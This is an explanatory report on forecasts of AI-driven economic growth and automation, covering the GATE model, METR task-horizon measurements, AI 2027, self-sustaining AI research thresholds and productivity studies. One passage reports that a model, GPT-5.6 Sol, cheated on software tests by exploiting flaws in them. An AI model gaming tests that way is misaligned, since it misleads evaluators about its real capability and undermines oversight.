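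Part of the slow scenario's acceleration may also have little to do with AI. The simulation assumes that "other sources" initially reduce productivity by 0.6% a year and that this drag slowly fades to zero. Once the drag is gone, growth would be at least 0.6 points higher, more than the whole simulated rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. How much of that gain arrives by 2075 depends on how quickly the drag fades.

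Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists see as serious constraints on growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but rejects the pace of automation. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

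That is correct within the model, and the fast scenario shows that Jones and Tonetti's equations don't rule out an explosion. The evidence for 2030 is thinner, because Bayesian Investor relies on the growing length of the computer tasks that AI can complete and assumes that physical work will follow. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

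### How GATE turns computing power into output

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has three modules.

The AI development module turns investment into effective computing power, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. The money pays for chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software.

The automation module turns effective computing power into work. The amount used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the amount used to run the trained models determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks.

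The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, human labour and ordinary capital into output. Users can add a fixed resource, such as land. Part of the output pays for more computing power, which in turn contributes to later output.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest each year to maximise the value of present and future consumption. Expanding too quickly costs extra. In the standard version, the planner knows the future, including how much computing power each further step of automation needs. One add-on makes the planner uncertain about this, and another makes the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research.

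Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says that GATE has more than forty parameters and warns that the add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. Some inputs are based on data. *Announcing GATE* says that the model builds on Epoch AI's research into algorithmic progress and returns to R&D. But no data can show how much computing power it would take to automate every task, or how efficient hardware can eventually become. Modellers have to use their own judgement for these, and GATE draws on theoretical work by Hans Moravec and Ajeya Cotra for the link between computing power and automation.

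Estimates of when AI will do half of all tasks depend heavily on the judgement about how much effective computing power full automation needs. As an illustration not taken from GATE, suppose that AI's share of tasks rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective computing power, and that this power grows tenfold a year. AI's share then reaches half in five years if full automation is ten such increases away, and in ten years if it is twenty away. If effective computing power grows only threefold a year, these times roughly double.

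Epoch AI released its GATE model with predictions of trillion-dollar investments in infrastructure, 30% annual growth and full automation within decades. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode about the model, highlights the default scenario, in which the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, conclude that AI-driven growth surges more easily than expected, and that much larger investments in AI would be worthwhile. They contrast this with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

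The early date is probably partly due to the planner, who knows that AI will transform the economy and so invests heavily at once. Real investors wait for evidence, and Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. The 23% is therefore a poor forecast for companies in 2027, since it reflects what might happen in an ideally informed world.

Epoch AI lists other limitations of GATE. The model doesn't account for shortages of training data, and it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Its list of tasks is fixed and doesn't separate manual from cognitive work. It also omits productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes its results too low, other things being equal.

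Outside reviewers were fairly positive. Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper, thought it handled the reinvestment of AI earnings in chip factories better than earlier models of AI takeoff. Golub called the assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of AI models controversial, and asked how the cost of running a model rises with its size. He still valued the equations as "a starting point to argue about".

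### If AI did half of all tasks

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines were already doing more than half of all tasks before 1975, but growth did not accelerate sharply. For a comparison with GATE, it is more useful to ask what happens when AI automates half of the tasks that people still do.

In the weak-links formula, the gain in output depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they stay idle and AI does its half of the tasks in unlimited quantities, output rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), or 1.35 with a σ of 0.3. If they move to the remaining human tasks, each of those gets twice as much labour and the factor doubles to 2.7. GATE lets users choose between these two extremes. The next table spreads each gain evenly over different periods, assuming buildings and other capital keep pace and leaving out other sources of growth.

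| Time for AI to take over half of human tasks | Yearly growth, workers idle, σ = 0.3 | Yearly growth, workers move, σ = 0.3 | Yearly growth, workers move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 years | 6.1% | 22% | 32% |

If automation takes 40 years, which is the historical pace, and workers move, growth is close to Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. Shortening that to five years, with the same weak links, gives growth close to GATE's default result for 2027. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth by about half, whereas cutting the automation time from 40 years to five increases it almost ninefold. The assumed pace of automation therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two models.

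Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on decades in which engineers had to build a different machine or program for almost every task. GATE bases its pace on computing power, on the assumption that one general technology can learn all of these tasks. The automation rate since 1950 is of little use for predicting the next decade if GATE's assumption is the better description of AI, but computing power is the poorer guide if each industry still has to adapt its equipment, rules and working methods task by task.

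Faster automation also makes it less likely that workers can change jobs in time. If cognitive work is half of all paid work, as in Jones and Tonetti's example, AI could automate that half without robots. Most of the remaining tasks would then be physical. To produce the table's 22% growth, office workers would have to become electricians and carers within five years. If none of them did, growth would be about 6%.

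## Task lengths and the date of automation

Many AI forecasters estimate the pace of automation from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), introduced this measure. If the trend since 2019 continues from November 2025, AI models will be able to complete month-long software tasks in July 2028, or in February 2027 if the trend since 2024 continues instead.

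### How METR measures a task horizon

A model's task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do a task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI models then try the same task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

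success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and k is about 0.6. The curve then gives a success rate of 20% on tasks ten times as long as the horizon and 80% on tasks a tenth as long, so the model's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

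METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that a 12-hour horizon means the model can work alone for 12 hours. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

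The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The people who set the human times knew as little about the project as a new employee would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling a task's length therefore doesn't add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale.

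### How the start date decides the slope

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that set a record, and the slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, 11 of them record-setters, on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take people 8 hours or more. METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

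The longest horizon in the January table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A work month of 167 hours is 31 times as long, so reaching it would take about five doublings. The next table extends each of METR's three trends from that point.

| Models included | Doubling time | Work week (40 hours) | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
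| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | June 2027 | July 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Changing the trend's start date moves the projected date for a time horizon of one work month by almost 18 months. METR's margin of error has a smaller effect. For the trend since 2023, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the projected date between May 2027 and February 2028. The interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, moves the date by a similar amount.

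A later start date leaves out models built by older methods, but it makes the slope depend on fewer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and a line from there to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 113 days. The doubling time would be 182 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and 76 days if it were at the top.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR enlarged its task set, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This change alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original study's authors explains that good tasks are costly to make, so METR made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

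Published extrapolations can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits straight lines to data starting in 2019 and in 2023, then extends them to tasks of up to a work year. It repeats the fit on 10,000 resampled sets of models to get a range of dates. The paper acknowledges that this range reflects uncertainty from the sample of models but not from METR's choice of tasks.

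### When the test becomes too easy

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By February 2026, METR (2026) described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The set contained no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the long end of the curve for the best models.

In March, METR (2026) examined how much its results depended on the method. It had just corrected a penalty in the fitting procedure that made every curve too shallow, and this had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The further changes it tried most affected Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

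| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only unpublished tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using only unpublished tasks and allowing for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row looks paradoxical because better results on short tasks lower the horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve predicts more successes on long tasks, where there are few results to contradict it. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

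The human times are also rough. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR's correction for this is very uncertain because it extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise.

The horizon is lower on unpublished tasks almost entirely because of a few published AI research problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thinks the results are probably genuine, but a handful of tasks can still change a horizon by 40%.

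Using 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours delays every later milestone by about five months, assuming a 131-day doubling time. The choice of start date can delay them much more. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours after the March correction.

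Later models made the problem worse. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that its horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR endorsed neither figure.

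In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model released in April 2027 would complete tasks that take a work month.

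The new tasks also tested judgement. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extrapolating the trend from tasks that a program can check may therefore give too early a date for the automation of research, because research also requires choosing the right questions.

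### AI 2027 and curves that reach infinity

The best-known forecast based on task horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, described it as closer to an 80th-percentile fast case than to the group's median forecast.

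One version of the underlying forecast assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, whatever its initial length. Starting from 5 minutes instead of 5 hours would delay reaching a horizon of 100 work years by four months, compared with about two years on an exponential trend.

The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that the data barely constrained such curves. METR's later figures illustrate the point. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes in November 2025. A curve with a constant doubling time of 151 days passes through both points. So does a curve whose first doubling takes 199 days and whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before. Between the two points, the curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.5, while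 METR's intervals for individual models often span a factor of two in each direction. However, only the second curve reaches infinity, which it does in August 2028.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, one kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against a strong acceleration over the whole period, but weaker evidence against a mild acceleration or one that began recently.

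Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, conceded some errors and revised the model, but he defended the assumption of acceleration. An AI system that could do any task a person can do would in effect have an unlimited horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. This is a good argument that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential if such systems are possible. But it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure, so both remain judgements.

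### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced its forecast from earlier that year with the AI Futures Model. The new model uses the task horizon to estimate, in four steps, how much effective computing power automated research needs.

1. The modellers relate past horizons to the effective computing power of the models that achieved them.
2. They choose the horizon that an automated coder would need, and extrapolate to the effective computing power at which models would reach it. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI system that the leading company would keep in preference to its human programmers, if it had to give up one or the other.
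3. As models approach that level, they speed up coding and so research. Better algorithms raise effective computing power sooner, which brings the automated coder forward.
4. After coding, the main limit is "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run. Once AI systems surpass people at this too, further progress depends on the returns to research, as in the models described earlier.

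Data on past computing power and measured horizons constrain the first step. The horizon required in the second step is a judgement, because no company has yet replaced its programmers and shown how long it must be. The next table applies the simple trend from Opus 4.5 to several possible horizon requirements, assuming a first doubling of 131 days and no research speed-up.

| Horizon an automated coder needs | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
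|---|---|---|
| 1 work month | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 1 work year | December 2028 | January 2028 |
| 10 work years | February 2030 | June 2028 |
| 100 work years | May 2031 | October 2028 |

If the doubling time of task lengths is constant, the choice of requirement for automation moves the predicted date by more than three and a half years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, that choice matters much less, but the date then depends on how quickly the doubling time is assumed to shrink.

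The feedback in the third step has a moderate effect before the automated coder arrives. Suppose the requirement is 10 work years and each doubling of the horizon raises the speed of progress by 5%. The automated coder would arrive in March 2029 instead of February 2030, and progress would by then be about 1.8 times as fast.

AI help with research may already have contributed to the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. A modeller who fits shrinking doubling times to that period and then adds a research speed-up may therefore count this effect twice, once in the trend and again in the speed-up.

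The group's members enter their own ranges for the uncertain parameters, so they get different dates from the same equations. The December 2025 version gave representative dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as Isshiki (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. These were about four years later than the previous forecast. Isshiki says the dates moved later because the new model includes limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

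With METR's tasks nearly saturated, the group added coding uplift (a measure of how much AI increases programmers' output) and AI companies' revenue as further anchors in August 2026. An anchor pairs today's value of some indicator with the value expected at a milestone. For example, suppose uplift is 2 today and doubles with every tenfold rise in effective computing power. If an automated coder requires an uplift of 16, reaching it will take three more tenfold rises, or five if the requirement is 64.

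Revenue is easier to measure than uplift and can't saturate as a test does, but it depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt new tools. With either anchor, forecasters must still judge where the milestone lies. The group wrote that its dates became only slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

### The November revision and some simpler models

Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

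Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

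They compared the full model with several simpler ones that have fewer parameters.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
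| Extrapolation of Anthropic's reported levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the full model that assumes progress continues at its recent rate, without further acceleration from automation. The two dates depend on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. The full model gives an earlier date partly because it includes this acceleration, and partly because the runs that pass the filter usually start with better research taste.

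The simple methods are easier to check, and a reader can see which trend each one extends. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on overlapping information about recent progress at Anthropic, and several rely on measures that the company or its staff reported. They also leave out bottlenecks that might appear only at higher levels of automation. METR noticed no major obstacle for the next 12 months but said it wasn't confident of that.

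The February 2027 date warrants particular caution. If fewer than 4% of the runs reach a speed-up of 1.7, the filtered result comes from the extreme end of the original ranges. Keeping only those runs also treats METR's estimate as nearly exact. If the estimate is instead ten times as likely under the fast runs as under the others, the fast runs' share should rise from 4% to about 29%, leaving most of the weight on slower runs. Lifland and colleagues also try keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which makes the forecast later because it excludes runs that grew faster.

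They looked for the reason their model had missed the acceleration, but could not reach strong conclusions. If the fault lies in the equations rather than the parameters, the filtered forecast won't correct it, because filtering only selects among runs of the same model.

### If computing power grows more slowly

All these extrapolations assume that companies can keep up the growth in inputs that produced the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose estimate of algorithmic progress appears earlier, tested what happens if they can't. Their rule is

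future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future growth in computing power / past growth in computing power)

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker apply the rule that if the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. This implies that algorithmic progress slows too, since otherwise the horizon's growth rate would fall by less than half. They use OpenAI's past data and its spending forecasts to 2030, and then hold growth at its 2029–2030 rate. They find longer delays for longer tasks and for higher reliability.

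In an invented example, the horizon starts at 320 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every 131 days for two years. Growth in computing power then halves, and the doubling time rises to 262 days. The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6.

| Milestone | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Work month, half the time | None |
| Work month, 80% of the time | 12 months |
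| Work year, half the time | 13 months |
| Work year, 80% of the time | 27 months |

Models reach the first milestone before the slowdown begins. Each doubling still needed after that point adds another 131 days, so the most demanding milestone is delayed the most. Future chip supply therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects research to require long, reliable work than to one who thinks month-long tasks at 50% reliability are enough.

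The rule does not account for AI speeding up research. According to Infobae, METR is sure that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. If that is right, progress at one company, at least, has already departed from the rule, and AI labour could offset some of a future slowdown. The size of that offset depends on whether labour can replace experiments, and the data from four companies were not enough to determine this.

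### How the forecasts have fared

The long-run trend in METR's time horizons, extended from January's table, would reach a work week in June 2027, while the trend since 2024 would reach it in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly reached about a work week. This favours the faster trend, although METR changed the tasks between the January table and the Astra result.

The record of *AI 2027* is more mixed. In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team estimated that progress had run at about two thirds of the scenario's pace, and moved its likely date for artificial general intelligence to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, benchmark scores and data centre construction raised that average considerably, while the uplift from AI was only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue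 was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it.

By November, the authors thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and suggests that many forecasters were accounting for evidence they should have used earlier.

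The group's dates have moved back by about four years and then forward by several, all in under two years. The dates are for different milestones, so the size of each move is approximate. But forecasts that change this much with each new kind of evidence should have wider ranges than any single version of the model has given.

The sharpest disagreement now is over how long a task models can handle in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

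Naam's evidence is closer to the work whose automation forecasters want to date, and METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks. But records of use also depend on which tasks employees choose to hand over, and these records cover only a few months at one company. METR's data on Anthropic suggest that research can speed up considerably while people still direct it, so short horizons on real work don't rule out a large speed-up. Short horizons are better evidence against the early dates for systems that would replace researchers altogether.

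## A threshold test with 2026 data

AI can speed up a company's research a great deal without setting off self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration that continues without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to that point. They calculated that to reach it, a one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to raise research effort by about 15%. They estimated that a one-point gain had recently raised it by about 9%.

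### The condition

In the single-sector model, doubling software efficiency doubles AI research labour by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues split this step in two: how much better algorithms raise AI's capability, and how much more capable AI raises research effort, their name for research input. Progress then accelerates on its own if

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

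Each factor is an elasticity, so the product is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that a 1% gain produces after one pass around the loop.

To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the number of benchmarks as 37. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

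Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points each time it doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing power, so they also use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms. The scale of the index doesn't matter. If Epoch AI awarded half as many points for the same improvement, 6.5 would become 3.25, but each point would be worth twice as much research effort.

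### Threshold and estimate

For returns to research, Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio of growth rates. They take algorithmic progress to be 3x a year and assume that research input also triples, because staff and computing power have both grown at roughly that rate. Returns to research are therefore 1, and the threshold is

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Research effort must rise by about 15% for each ECI point. If switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

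No one has measured this response directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI as without it. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain gives

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% a point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56. At that strength, the loop more than doubles the eventual effect of any improvement in algorithms, but it can't keep progress accelerating. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

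The 9% is an average, but the condition depends on the latest improvements. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to four times over the last six. The average would still be 9%, but the last six points would have added about 16% each, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

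In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of its authors, call the calibration a very loose first draft. They consider the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

### Changing the inputs

The next table varies the inputs one or two at a time. The first row is from the paper, and the others are illustrative calculations. The loop strength is the product of the three factors, and acceleration requires a value above 1.

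| Assumption | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10x a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5x a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research input grows 4x a year | 19% | 9% | 0.45 |
| Staff are twice as productive | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Staff are 1.4 times as productive | 15% | 2% | 0.14 |
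| Staff are four times as productive, labour is a third of research cost | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Staff are twice as productive, labour is a third of research cost | 15% | 1% | 0.09 |

The estimated 9% exceeds the threshold only at the 10x rate, Anson Ho's estimate for the whole training process. But that rate fits poorly with the other inputs. At 6.5 points per factor of e, a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds 15 points a year, and training computing power growing 4 to 5x a year would add about another 10. Yet Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after 3.7 Sonnet and scored only 16 points higher. For both sources together to add 16 points a year, capability would have to rise by about 4.2 points per factor of e instead of 6.5, which raises the threshold from 7% to 11%, above the estimated 9%.

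The labour correction is harder to dismiss. A survey of staff measures how much more people produce, but labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this but don't adjust the 9% for it. If labour is a third of research cost, quadrupling its output raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The adjustment would reduce the 9% to 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold.

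Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the response from spending. They cite data implying that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30% more running copies of the AI. Multiplying this by the share of research spending used to run AI gives the response of research effort. Even at the upper value, reaching the threshold would require that share to be about half. A response of 9% would require a share of at least 29%, and they think the true share is still low. Either the staff survey overstates the gain or the estimate for one ECI point, which combines two older studies, is too low.

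OpenAI has published one relevant figure, though it is hard to use. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The growth suggests that OpenAI's researchers find AI increasingly useful, and that research input may be growing faster than 3x a year. If so, returns to research are below 1 and the threshold is higher, unless algorithms are also improving faster.

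These figures omit a second loop that could make the total effect stronger. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to run AI, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in an appendix. If AI labour makes up a tenth of research input and returns to research are 1 for both kinds of algorithm, adding the loop raises the total strength from 0.56 to 0.63. The total would reach 1 if AI labour made up about 44% of research input.

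### What randomised trials found

Randomised trials measure productivity most directly, but the available ones cover ordinary software development, not AI research. METR (2026) describes two. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

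That result describes tools that are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced task times by 18%, equivalent to working 1.22 times as fast, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, AI reduced task times by 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

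METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

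The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an average speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. It also tests how much the missing tasks could matter by assigning them deliberately high values, which gives a speed-up of about 20%, still far below fourfold.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or giving every developer the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but might deter even more of those who dislike working without AI.

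### What workers report

Surveys are cheaper and can cover newer tools, but people are bad at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points on average.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about AI's effect on speed and on value. Speed measures how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, while value covers everything the person contributes. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the wording of the question.

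The difference arises partly because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose AI shortens a researcher's main work from 20 days to 14. While experiments run, the researcher spends the other six days on data dashboards that would have taken 40 days by hand but are worth only two days of the main work. The researcher has done 60 days of work in 20, a threefold gain in speed, but the value produced has risen only 1.1-fold.

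Even the answers about value may be too high. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public results METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated the value of their work.

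On one of the questions, the median worker estimated a gain of 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. That is an increase of about 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so these workers expected growth in AI's contribution to slow. Cunningham and colleagues instead expect each improvement in AI to add more than the last.

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should limit how much added low-value tasks inflate the estimate. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers overestimate such effects.

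### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic also tracks how much of its work Claude does and how well. All these measures rose quickly, but none shows how much faster research advanced.

| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Engineers still direct and review the work |
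| Speeding up code that trains a small model | From 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026 | The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judges success |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher | 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off course |

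When Anthropic repeated the last test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude's research judgement is improving, but the 64% doesn't mean it is already better than a researcher's.

Anthropic has also found that reviewing code has become a bottleneck. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that these would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research.

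### Low-hanging fruit

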